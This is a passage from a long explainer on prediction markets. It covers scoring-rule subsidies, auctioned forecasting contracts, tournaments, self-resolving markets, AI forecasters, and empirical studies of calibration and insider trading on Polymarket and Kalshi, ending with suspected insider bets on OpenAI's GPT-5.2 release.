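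A modest subsidy also pays experts poorly. Suppose an expert charges $200 an hour. With b at $1,000, moving the price from 50 cents to a well-founded 60 earns her about $20 on average, or six minutes' pay. Moving it from 80 cents to 90 earns her about $37. If the sponsor raised b to $100,000, she would earn about $2,000 and $3,700 on those trades, but the sponsor could lose more than $69,000 on a single question. The money also goes to whoever corrects the price first. If the engineer moves it from 50 cents to 1 cent, she takes $683 of the possible $693, and an analyst who has spent a week on the question but trades after her gets almost nothing.

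The engineer may not be free to trade. If she has agreed to keep the company's plans secret, a subsidy doesn't release her from that promise, and a larger subsidy makes the promise more tempting to break. Her employer could let her share what she knows by running a market for its own staff. According to Ostrovsky, Ford, Chevron, Best Buy and General Electric have all used market scoring rules internally. But the company would learn from an internal market, while outsiders would still have to guess whether the release had slipped to February.

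## Can a buyer pay for forecasts directly, without a market?

A buyer who wants to know whether the AI company will release its model by 31 December can pay a forecaster. The no-trade theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers trades that only move money between people, and here the buyer also gets a forecast that can improve his decisions. He hires the forecaster because she knows more than he does, which is what he would worry about if they were betting against each other.

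Suppose the buyer thinks a release is 50% likely, and values a forecast at $100,000 × (0.25 − s), where s is its squared penalty. A forecast of 50% always has a penalty of 0.25, so it is worth nothing to him. A certain and correct forecast is worth $25,000. The analyst can spend $5,000 on research that will leave her either 80% or 20% confident of a release. Her average penalty would then be 0.16, making her forecast worth $9,000 to him on average, so both gain if he pays her between $5,000 and $9,000.

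Choosing the contract is the hard part. If the buyer pays a flat fee, the forecaster can skip the research and report 50%. The earlier contract, which paid $1,000 minus $1,000 times the penalty, rewards honesty, but doing the research would raise her expected pay by only $90. The buyer would have to raise the stakes from $1,000 to about $56,000 to cover the cost of her research. He can't calculate that figure because he doesn't know how good her research is or what it costs, and she has a reason to exaggerate both.

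### Auctioning the contract

*Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2014) solves this problem with an auction for a forecasting contract. The contract pays the expert what her forecast turns out to be worth to the buyer, using a proper scoring rule built from the buyer's valuation. Experts bid before they do any research, and the highest bidder wins the contract and pays the second-highest bid.

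The analyst expects to receive $9,000 and spend $5,000 on research, so she bids $4,000. A rival whose equally good research would cost $6,000 bids $3,000. The analyst wins, pays the rival's bid of $3,000 and expects a profit of $1,000. On average, the buyer pays out what the forecast is worth to him, and he keeps the $3,000.

No expert gains by misstating her bid, because it affects whether she wins but not what she pays. The winner receives the full value of her research to the buyer, so she does it exactly when that value exceeds her cost. The buyer is as well off as if he employed the second-best expert and could see her costs and her work. Unlike in an earlier design by Clemen, he doesn't have to learn anyone's costs.

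Proposals for "accuracy agreements" apply a similar auction to large batches of questions. A client might publish 50 quantities to forecast, a rough opening forecast for each and a scoring formula. A firm that expected to earn $25,000 from the contract might bid $23,000 for it. A year later, the client would score the forecasts and pay the firm accordingly. The firm could forecast whole probability distributions, which are awkward to trade as event contracts. It could also subsidise its own prediction market if the extra accuracy would earn back the subsidy.

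The client would have to write and settle the questions, work that consultancies often do. In the United States, a payment that depends on how an event turns out might also count as gambling. The idea is still speculative, and its proponents suggest starting with contracts below $5,000.

### What the winner learns by winning

In Braverman and Oshri's model, the experts start with the same prior and know what their own research is worth, so they learn nothing useful from a rival's bid. If they already have opinions when they bid, the reasoning behind the no-trade theorem applies again.

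Suppose five firms bid for the buyer's contract. One thinks a release is 80% likely and expects to earn $9,000 by reporting that estimate. A firm that agrees with the buyer's 50% expects to earn nothing, because the contract pays only for improving on that number. If the first firm wins, it learns that none of the others was as sure that 50% was wrong. They may have seen the same evidence and found little in it. If the right estimate is 60%, the firm will lose $3,000 on average by reporting 80%, but it could earn $1,000 on average by reporting 60%.

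A firm can also win because it overrates its own skill. Suppose each of the five firms would earn $20,000 from a large contract, but misjudges this by up to $6,000 in either direction. On average, the highest of the five estimates is $24,000 and the second-highest is $22,000. If the firms bid their estimates, the winner pays the second-highest bid, on average $22,000, for a contract worth $20,000. Economists call this the winner's curse. To avoid it, a firm should bid what it would think the contract was worth if it learned that no other firm would pay as much.

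The buyer stands to gain when an analyst overbids, but he may have trouble collecting. If the analyst reports 80% and the company doesn't release the model, the contract requires her to pay $39,000 on top of her $3,000 bid. An analyst who can't pay that much has less reason to bid carefully. Braverman and Oshri compare two contracts for an expert who is 90% sure of an event. One pays her $1,000 if she is right and costs her $8,000 if she is wrong. The other pays $889,000 and costs $8 million. She expects to make $100 from either, but she may be able to afford only the first.

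If the payments were capped, the contract could no longer both reward honesty and pay, on average, exactly what the forecast is worth to the buyer. Braverman and Oshri prove that no other contract does both. They instead suggest limiting the forecasts an expert may give. If the analyst can afford to lose only $10,000, she may report only forecasts between 43% and 57%, so she could not tell the buyer that her forecast is 80%.

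The buyer also hires only one expert through the auction. If one employee knows whether training succeeded and another knows whether the safety team has approved, the buyer needs both. Braverman and Oshri see little hope of a general solution, because the value of one expert's research can depend on what the other can find out.

### Prizes for the best forecasters

A tournament is simpler to run. Participants risk nothing and the sponsor knows the cost in advance, but a prize for the top places rewards people for beating one another rather than for being accurate. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020) gives the example of a contest to predict Joe Biden's margin in Georgia. A close race was probably the most likely result, but most forecasts were bunched there, so a more extreme forecast had a better chance of first place.

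Suppose ten forecasters compete for a $1,000 prize on one question, and all of them think a release is 60% likely. If they all report 60%, they tie and each expects $100. A forecaster who reports 100% while the others report 60% wins the whole prize if the release happens, so she expects $600. Once others copy her, a forecaster can expect more by reporting 0%. The contest can settle with six people reporting 100% and four reporting 0%. Each then expects $100 and cannot gain by switching, even though none of them has reported the 60% she believes.

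Prizes also discourage forecasters from sharing information. If one of the ten learns for certain that the release is coming and the others still report 60%, she wins $1,000. If she tells them, all ten report 100% and she gets $100. Under an ordinary scoring-rule contract, telling them would cost her nothing, because her pay wouldn't depend on their scores.

With more questions, exaggeration becomes a poor strategy, because a forecaster would have to be lucky many times. A commenter replying to the post on behalf of Metaculus thought that more than 20 questions would probably be enough, and added that paying people in proportion to their accuracy would amount to betting and run into legal problems.

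Another remedy is to hold a lottery for a fixed prize, in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises in proportion to her own score. She then does best by reporting honestly, however much she dislikes risk. Braverman and Oshri report that Hossain and Okui found that a rule of this kind produced better probabilities than the squared penalty. To encourage forecasters to share information, a sponsor can pay the whole group for the accuracy of its joint forecast.

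Forecasters can still improve their averages by choosing easy questions. A forecaster with an average squared penalty of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* suggests requiring everyone to answer every question.

### Paying before anyone knows the answer

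All these designs need an outcome to score forecasts against. Some questions won't resolve for decades, and others never will, such as whether a policy caused a fall in unemployment.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose scoring each forecast against a later one. Forecasters report in turn, each seeing all the earlier reports, and after every report there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The payments follow a market scoring rule, with the final forecast f standing in for the outcome. A forecaster who moves the forecast from q to r receives

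b × [f × ln(r / q) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − r) / (1 − q))]

dollars. With b at $1,000, someone who moves it from 50% to 70% earns $167 if the final forecast is 80%, whether or not the event ever happens. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's reports and has evidence of her own, so her forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. An earlier forecaster might exaggerate to mislead her, so the flat-fee group is included to bring enough independent evidence to correct the exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium if forecasters have a common prior, assume one another to be rational and have signals that are independent given the outcome.

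The final forecaster has great power over everyone else's pay. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) explains that random closing keeps her from using that power, because she doesn't know she is last. The paper also questions the assumption that each person takes part only once, and predicts difficulties in opening the market to everyone. Someone with several accounts could make a forecast under one name and confirm it under another.

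Honest reporting is only one of the possible equilibria. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody earns anything for improving it. This is an advantage over older designs, which paid people merely for agreeing. But suppose everyone expects the final forecast to be 99%, whatever the evidence. The first person to report 99% then earns $637, and anyone who later moves away from it loses money. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms that pay people by comparing their reports have been tested only a few times, with mixed results.

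Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, propose a different market design for scientific hypotheses. Experts receive equal amounts of play money, trade on the hypothesis and talk in a public chat. Once no one has traded for an announced period, a random draw settles the market. If the last price is 80 cents, YES has an 80% chance of winning. The organiser invites everyone to trade as if the truth would decide the result, and to publish their evidence after trading. The organiser can later exchange the play money for real rewards.

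An expert has evidence that would raise the probability from 50% to 80%. She buys YES at 50 cents and then publishes the evidence. If it convinces the other participants, they push the price to 80 cents, and she expects to gain 30 cents per contract. If she keeps it secret, they have no reason to follow her and can push the price back down. On an ordinary exchange, she would want to hide her evidence while she was buying.

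Publishing the reasons for a forecast can matter a great deal. Suppose three explanations are equally likely, and one expert has ruled out the second while another has ruled out the third. Both give the first explanation a probability of 50%. If they exchange only these numbers, they can't tell whether they have ruled out the same explanation, and they could end up anywhere between 50% and 100%. Once they say what they have ruled out, both know the answer. Osipov and Osipov cite an experiment by Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer in which people traded on the order in which three genes activate one another. The final price was right every time when all the information was public, but when traders had to infer private information from prices, they failed to combine it in half the cases.

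But nothing in the rules connects the final price to the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a self-resolving market "a bubble without a fundamental value", because a trader profits by predicting what others will believe. Osipov and Osipov's equilibrium requires each expert to believe that the others are following the invitation, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. Osipov and Osipov concede that their arguments that the equilibrium is robust, including against collusion, aren't fully rigorous.

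One market on whether scientific findings would replicate paid out at its final prices because the replications took too long. Its forecasts were right for about 75% of the replications. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, since the traders had expected real results to decide their pay. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling a market on evidence submitted by participants rather than on the last forecast. That gives traders something firmer to predict, but the market needs a reliable way to check the evidence.

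### Markets against polls

The best comparison of markets with direct questioning comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Pavel Atanasov and his co-authors report the first experiment in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a market with an order book or to a "prediction poll", in which people stated probabilities and were scored for accuracy. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that some worked alone and others in teams of up to 15.

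Across 261 events, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and adjusted the result for calibration. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions.

*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared team polls with a market that used Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. It also compared ordinary forecasters with "superforecasters", most of whom had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. The table gives average Brier scores on 136 questions. Lower scores are better. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always said 50% on yes/no questions would score 0.5.

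| | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Elite forecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The elite's 21% advantage was statistically significant, even though the elite groups were less than a third of the size, while the difference between markets and polls was not (p = 0.13). A plain average of elite forecasts also beat the fully weighted forecast of the ordinary teams. The elite were better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, but were no better calibrated than the others.

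The market's design may partly explain why it did better than in 2017. In a separate randomised test with over 1,300 people, the market scoring rule was more accurate than an order book, especially on questions with few traders. The elite comparison is less reliable because most elite forecasters chose their system or stayed with the kind they knew.

Traders also have information that their trades don't reflect. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people trade and state their beliefs. Forecasts that combined prices with stated beliefs were significantly more accurate than prices alone.

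For a buyer, whom to ask therefore probably matters more than whether to use a market or a poll. But finding the elite forecasters took several years and thousands of volunteers, and these experiments tested ways of collecting forecasts more than ways of paying for them. The markets used play money, and in the later seasons anyone who made at least 25 forecasts received a $250 gift certificate. The questions were about world politics, where few participants could have had inside information, so the experiments don't show whether an engineer would reveal a secret launch date to a poll.

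### If the forecaster is an AI system

Small subsidies don't pay for human experts' time. The expert who corrected a price from 50 cents to 60, for example, could expect only $20. In 2026 some advocates argued that AI forecasters would remove this obstacle because they cost little to run and would work on any question, including dull ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks that even markets with $10 of trading could then produce fairly good information. If an AI system needs $1 of computing to make the same correction, a sponsor can cover that by setting b at $50, which risks no more than $35.

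Critics reply that the buyer could spend the $35 on 35 forecasts and take the median, without a market. Copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so the last 34 forecasts may add little, but a market made up of those copies would have the same weakness. Buying directly also lets a company give an AI forecaster confidential data and keep the answer to itself. The critics seem to be right about any question that a capable system can answer from material the buyer can supply.

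AI systems had not yet caught up with the best human forecasters in 2026. That year, the trend on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, suggested that AI would match superforecasters in about May 2027. Metaculus's own data suggested that AI would match its professional forecasters in June 2027. The two projects use different methods and questions, so the agreement between their estimates makes them somewhat more credible, but both dates depend on past trends continuing.

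An AI trader may also profit from work that is of little use to someone buying forecasts. The owner of one agent on Manifold, a play-money site, estimated that it used about $10 of computing a week and won play money worth roughly the same. Much of its advantage seemed to come from trading in obscure markets, reacting quickly to news and closely reading the rules for settling each question.

A market still has one advantage over a direct purchase, because the buyer doesn't need to know whom to ask. An AI forecaster can study every job advert and computing contract the company has published. But if the only sign of a delay is in an internal schedule, the buyer needs someone who has seen it. An open market offers that person a reward without the buyer having to find her.

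## How much private information do real market prices contain?

Someone who sees YES at 60 cents on an exchange can't tell how much of the engineer's knowledge is in the price, because she doesn't know what the engineer knows. In a laboratory market, the experimenters decide what each trader knows, so they can compare the price with the one that would result if all the traders shared their information.

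### Laboratory markets

In *Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information* (1982), Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder had people trade an asset whose payout depended on which of two or three states the experimenters had drawn. Payouts also differed between traders, so people had a reason to trade even if everyone knew the state. In the most important rounds, the experimenters told half the traders the state. Over repeated rounds, the other half learned to infer it from the bidding. Prices settled near the level they would have reached if everyone had known the state, and the insiders lost most of their advantage.

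In that experiment information only had to spread from some traders to others. Plott and Sunder's *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988) tested whether a market could combine it. There were three possible states, X, Y and Z. If the state was X, the experimenters told some traders that it wasn't Y and the rest that it wasn't Z. Nobody knew the answer, but any two traders with different clues could have worked it out together. The result depended on what they were trading:

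| What people traded | Did prices combine the clues? |
|---|---|
| One asset, with payouts that differed between traders | No |
| One asset, with the same payouts for everyone | Yes |
| A separate contract for each state | Yes |

When an asset pays some traders more than others, a high price is ambiguous, because the buyers may have learned something or may just be the traders it pays most. Robert Forsythe and Russell Lundholm (1990), in *Information Aggregation in an Experimental Market*, found that prices could combine traders' clues even when payouts differed, if traders had experience of the market and knew one another's payouts. Neither condition was enough alone.

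Brice Corgnet, Cary Deck and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, repeated the 1988 experiment with many more observations and largely failed to reproduce its main results. Their markets did aggregate information reliably when they combined the two successful designs, so that each state had its own contract and every contract paid the same to everyone. Most prediction markets are set up this way, which is encouraging. But the laboratory traders had clues that were certainly true and together settled the question, and the experimenters gave each clue to at least one trader. In the experiment on ambiguity described earlier, vaguer information was enough to make some markets do worse.

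### Markets inside companies

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets that Google, Ford and an anonymous producer of basic materials ran for their own staff. The markets had few traders and small prizes, and some of the people betting on a project had a personal interest in how it looked. Even so, the markets improved on the forecasts of the companies' own experts, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%.

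When traders beat a company's expert, that is better evidence of aggregation than a good record alone, because the expert already has the public information and some of the internal information. But we can't tell from the comparison whether the traders knew things the expert didn't or used the same information better.

The clearest bias was at Google, where traders overpriced outcomes that would be good for the company. Traders with more experience or better records bet against the biases, which generally shrank over time. An employer who reads such a market in its first months should probably treat good outcomes as less likely than the prices imply.

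### Calibration on public exchanges

On a public exchange, researchers can see prices and outcomes but not what the traders knew, so calibration is the easiest thing to test. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) tested it on 353 million trades from Kalshi and Polymarket and found that it varied widely by subject. On Kalshi, political contracts priced at 75 cents won about 89% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price won about 69%.

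Le summarises each pattern with a slope. Multiplying the log-odds of a price by the slope gives the log-odds of the corrected probability, if we ignore a second term for any general lean towards YES or NO. A slope of 1 means the price needs no correction, and a slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents. For Kalshi's political contracts between two days and a month before they closed, the slope was 1.83, which turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83%.

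Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of traders with limited budgets predicts an error in this direction. In the earlier example, squaring the price's odds recovers the strength of the evidence, which corresponds to a slope of 2. This similarity doesn't establish that limited budgets cause the error in real markets, and Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes is noise. But political prices evidently left out information that anyone could have found by studying past prices.

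Le also found that in Kalshi's political markets, the prices of large trades were less reliable than those of small ones. The average slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. One might expect the opposite from Kyle's model and from Glosten and Milgrom's, in which orders carry private information, but a large bet isn't necessarily well informed. The difference between large and small trades wasn't robust on Polymarket.

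Good calibration would not have settled whether prices contain private information either, because a market can be well calibrated using only public information, as the earlier market was when it always priced AI companies' deadlines at 60 cents. To find out, one has to look at events that only a few people knew about beforehand.

### Secret plans and scheduled decisions

In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) compared 208 unscheduled geopolitical events on Polymarket, including military strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic talks, with 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks. Central banks announce their meetings in advance, and analysts study their intentions closely. For each event, the researchers took the most heavily traded contract that paid out because of it and checked whether the contract's price was at least 50 cents before the first public report of the event.

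| Time before the news | Geopolitical events at 50 cents or more | Rate decisions at 50 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |

Among the geopolitical events, the median price a day before the news was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32 cents for both strikes and ceasefires. Governments often discuss talks in public before they happen but try to keep the timing of strikes secret. Contracts with more trading gave no earlier warning than others.

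These low prices didn't reflect the planners' private knowledge, but they don't mean that the market was badly calibrated. Fan and colleagues selected events that did happen, and a market that made perfect use of public information would still give many surprises a low price. The share at 50 cents or more rose to 64% six hours before the first report and 78% one minute before, so some information may have leaked out in the last hours. But an AI agent found and dated the reports by searching the web, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed earlier ones.

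Polymarket's own accuracy figure is hard to interpret because most of its yes/no markets settled at NO. In March 2025 it reported that its prices a month before settlement were on the right side of 50 cents in 90.4% of markets. But someone who always answered NO would have been right in 74% of the yes/no markets.

### Whether and when

The price of a contract with a deadline depends on both whether an event will happen and when. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, Polymarket's contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents, and its contract for one by 31 December traded at 75 cents. Traders thought a strike that year was likely, but the prices implied only about a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that it would come within the week if it happened by 31 December.

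Fan and colleagues call a set of such contracts a deadline ladder and use it to score the two parts of a forecast separately. The score is the logarithm of the probability that traders had given to what happened. Ignoring the contracts with even earlier deadlines, the score for the strike is

log₂(0.20) = log₂(0.75) + log₂(0.27)

or −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9, measured in bits. Traders lost little on whether a strike would happen and much more on when.

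Across 282 ladders on geopolitical questions, prices contained an average of 0.25 bits of information per day about whether an event would happen, beyond what could be inferred from how often such events happen. They contained only 0.04 bits about when it would happen, compared with a forecast that spread the same total probability evenly over time. So about one eighth of the information concerned timing, and the margin of error on that part includes zero. Almost all of it came on days when traders already thought the event more likely than not.

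Readers can get better short-term warnings from all the contracts in a ladder than from a single contract. Fan and colleagues compared the two methods, setting each to catch half of the events that happened within a week. With the whole ladder, 26.5% of the warnings were correct, and with a single contract, 21.1% were.

Contracts on AI releases usually have deadlines too, and the release date is often what insiders know and outsiders don't. Fan and colleagues didn't study companies, whose staff may be more willing to bet than military planners. Still, the price of a "by 31 December" contract may not reflect the company's internal schedule.

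### Who is skilled, and who is lucky?

Every Polymarket trade is on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow each account, though not the person behind it. Roberto Gómez-Cram and his co-authors studied 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025, and concluded that a small minority of accounts makes prices accurate. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method in detail.

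The test randomizes the direction of an account's bets and keeps everything else about them the same. For each event on which the account traded, a simulated coin toss determines whether its bets are reversed. Repeating this 10,000 times gives the range of profits the account could have made by luck. The account counts as skilled if its actual profit beats at least 95% of the simulations.

By this standard, 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners, 29% were lucky winners and about 67% lost money. The skilled winners and the market makers together took more than 30% of all gains, and the lucky winners took almost all the rest. Gómez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the skilled winners' trades predicted later prices and final outcomes. The majority did most of the trading without making prices more accurate.

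The 3% figure alone isn't strong evidence of skill, because up to 5% of accounts could pass a test like this by luck. There is better evidence that skill lasts. Of the accounts that passed on one random selection of events, 44% passed again on the others, compared with about 10% in published studies of mutual-fund managers. Total profit is a much worse guide to skill. ForkLog reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts counted as skilled.

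Skill in this sense needn't involve inside knowledge. As Nechepurenko points out, a winner might follow basketball injuries more closely than anyone else, have a better weather model or exploit price differences between exchanges. The test can't distinguish these people from an official who repeatedly bets on state secrets. It also misses someone who opens an account to place one informed bet, because half of the simulations would reproduce that bet exactly. The test classed three accounts as lucky even though they were suspected of inside knowledge about Venezuela.

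Fan and colleagues applied the same test to bets on deadline ladders, after dividing the profit on each trade into two parts. Suppose someone bought the contract for a strike on Iran by 28 February at 20 cents and made 80 cents. If she had known only that a strike would come by December, the contract would have been worth 27 cents to her, so that knowledge accounts for 7 cents of her profit and knowing the date accounts for the other 73.

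Of 71,133 accounts tested for skill at judging whether events would happen, 5.0% passed, which is what luck alone would produce. For timing, 7.8% of 13,241 accounts passed, and Fan and colleagues estimate that between 1.4% and 3.8% had real skill. The estimate rises to between 7% and 11% among accounts active in at least ten ladders. But once Fan and colleagues took the current price into account, the skilled accounts' recent trades didn't help predict whether an event would happen within three days. This may be because the trades had already moved the price, but it seems more likely that few of these traders knew the dates, since prices gave so little warning of strikes.

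### Looking for insiders

Gómez-Cram and his co-authors' first test misses one-time insiders, so they also looked for accounts that opened in the week before an event, traded only on that event, and stopped once it was settled. Each account also had to have traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. They found 1,950 such accounts, with an average profit of about $15,000.

The direction in which these accounts traded strongly predicted final outcomes, but this is much less impressive given that an account had to win to get on the list. Nechepurenko adds that the pattern also fits a new user who makes one lucky bet during a crisis, or an experienced trader who opens a new account for each event for privacy. Nobody has published a check of the list against known insiders. If every account on it belonged to an insider, the insiders' combined profit would be about $29 million,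 which is large for the people involved but small compared with the $13.76 billion traded.

Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched for suspicious bets instead of suspicious accounts, since an insider may know about one event and be ignorant about the rest. For each account's position in each market, they calculated a score from five things:

- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
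- its size compared with the same account's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event the account placed it
- how consistently the account bet on one side.

Mitts and Ofir's search for bets made with inside knowledge flagged 210,718 positions in two years of Polymarket data. These positions won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above what chance would produce, and earned about $143 million. But the search scored bets partly on profitability, so the flagged bets were bound to win more often than most. Mitts and Ofir call $143 million a lower bound because the search leaves out positions below $500 and insiders who deliberately bet small. That figure is a lower bound on insiders' profits only if most of the flagged bets used inside knowledge, and they acknowledge that some may be coincidences or hedges. Mitts considers the scope of the problem open for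 debate, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*.

Another finding avoids this circularity because it covers losing bets as well as winning ones. According to ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, more than half of all bets of at least $2,500 placed at 35 cents or less on Polymarket's military markets succeeded. If the prices had been well calibrated, at most 35% of those bets would have succeeded. Many of them may depend on the same few events, so a few surprises could produce the result. It still looks like some of the best statistical evidence that people with military secrets, or very good guesses, have been trading.

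Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits on Polymarket. A close study of the most successful accounts suggested that inside information was unlikely to explain their results. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, much like the makers on Kalshi.

### Profits and prices

A market could enrich many insiders and still give the public almost no warning, so insiders' profits don't measure how much the public learns from prices. An insider who buys YES at 17 cents shortly before the news and collects a dollar earns 83 cents because the price didn't yet reflect what she knew. Readers of the price benefit only if her buying raises it before the announcement.

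Nechepurenko has tried to measure the warning directly, as the share of a price's eventual move that happens before the news. If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 just before the news and pays $1, the score is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.5. The measure has proved hard to use. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, started with 12,708 markets on subjects where insiders were plausible and could calculate a score for only 88. The score stayed about the same for only 12 of those when the assumed time of the news shifted slightly. Many questions used words such as "strike" or "custody" without making clear which event would count. Even a high score can't show that insiders moved the price, because traders may have been responding to public hints.

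Bartlett and O'Hara adapted a measure from Kyle's model to estimate how much a given amount of buying moves prices on Kalshi. They found that informed trading affected prices more in single-name markets, where insiders are most likely, than in markets on broad statistics. This suggests that some of the insiders' information gets into prices.

Other common signs of informed trading are less reliable. Researchers without records of who accepted whose offer usually guess whether a buyer or a seller started each trade. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, assembled 1.2 billion trades with these records and found that two standard methods of guessing were right 49.8% and 50.5% of the time, no better than chance.

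They also calculated VPIN, a measure of how one-sided trading is, which many economists use as a sign of informed trading. Polymarket's forecasts were worse where VPIN was higher. The typical political market had a VPIN of 0.996 out of 1, which can hardly mean that almost everyone was informed. In prediction markets, one-sided trading may often just mean that many people are excited about the same outcome.

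Markets with wider spreads had more accurate forecasts. Qin and Yang attribute this to obscure markets attracting specialists while casual traders stay away. That would fit Glosten and Milgrom's model, in which the spread widens when more customers are informed. But these markets may also have had easier questions, which would improve their accuracy scores without any specialists.

### Beating public forecasts

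If a price is more accurate than the best public forecast, traders have either found new information or made better use of what was public. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, made this comparison for the 2024 US elections, using anonymised records of $338 million of trading on Kalshi. They wanted to know whether traders' politics had biased the price, and were not looking for insiders.

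The traders were unlike the electorate. They were 86% male, half were under 30, and most of the money came from areas that voted against Donald Trump. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to how their home areas voted. The most active traders, with more than 5,000 trades each, favoured Trump and had the highest returns. Crane and Strumpf see this as support for the marginal-trader hypothesis, which holds that a few active, unbiased traders can set an accurate price even if most participants are biased.

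This is good evidence that a price needn't reflect the politics of a market's users. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. In the presidential race, the squared penalties averaged between 0.166 and 0.185 for the four markets without tight betting limits, and between 0.241 and 0.252 for the three leading models based on polls. Someone who gave Trump a 50% chance every day would have scored 0.25, and someone who gave him 59% would have scored about 0.17. So the markets' advantage comes from a single event, Trump's win, to which they gave a probability several points higher than the models did. The seven battleground states add little evidence, because Trump won them all and the results were closely related.

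Kalshi's prices also did better than two poll-based models in 19 Senate races, but did worse than one of those models in 24 House districts, where total trading came to less than $250,000.

Company earnings offer many more separate events. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies contracts that pay out if a company's earnings exceed the average analyst forecast. Gómez-Cram reports that the day before the announcement, these markets were right 78% of the time and analysts 62%. However, large companies usually beat the average forecast, so someone who always bet on YES would also usually have been right. The markets' accuracy could count as evidence of private information only if it exceeded the accuracy of that rule.

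### What the traded questions are worth

A price can contain private information that is useless to anyone outside the market. Dan Schwarz, who created Google's current internal prediction market, audited Kalshi and Polymarket for useful questions in Asterisk (2026). He now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Of about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to March 2026, 13,500 remained after he removed sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and other subjects he considered useless. With the help of AI tools, he judged 6,797 of these potentially useful.

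The largest group, with 2,821 markets and $3.8 billion of trading, covered risks such as wars and bank failures. Schwarz thinks these markets help people follow a crisis already in the news but rarely detect a new one, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. In 2021, for instance, Kalshi's weekly questions on Covid-19 drew an average of only $8,000 each. One contract on whether German cases would pass a certain level stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, but cases did pass that level.

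Another 1,647 markets could help people interpret the news, but 85% of the money in them was on US interest rates, for which futures prices and professional economists already provide forecasts. Of the 1,710 markets on policy, Schwarz thought most highly of the 196 on tariffs. He also found 184 markets that could be used to hold leaders to their promises, but two thirds of the money in them was bet on the Epstein files.

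Schwarz found that markets with more trading were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship among shorter ones, which made up about three quarters of the sample. The accuracy of useful markets stopped improving in early 2025.

Dozens of markets on AI had drawn about $25 million. Many were bets on which model would lead a public ranking that week. Schwarz understood why people would want good forecasts of AI progress, but he doubted that these markets would help anyone choose a supplier or write a law. The ranking depends on users' votes, and a week's notice is too short for most decisions.

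Schwarz also distinguishes new information from private information that a market makes public. He thinks insiders probably know much more than anyone else about most short-term questions, so a price that seems to predict a product launch may only reflect what an employee already knew. He expects new information to come mainly from long-term questions, such as which cancer drugs will prove best over the next two years. But even among the questions he considers useful, most of the money goes to those that settle within 90 days.

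## What happens when AI company insiders trade on what they know?

Several people have apparently bet on a technology company's plans or data before the company made them public, as the engineer in the earlier examples did. The evidence against them ranges from suspicious timing to a criminal charge that has not yet gone to trial.

### Bets on OpenAI's launches

In early December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and The Information reported that four of the accounts had together made more than $13,000. Their success raised suspicions that the owners had inside information, but they could have made the same profit by guessing correctly.

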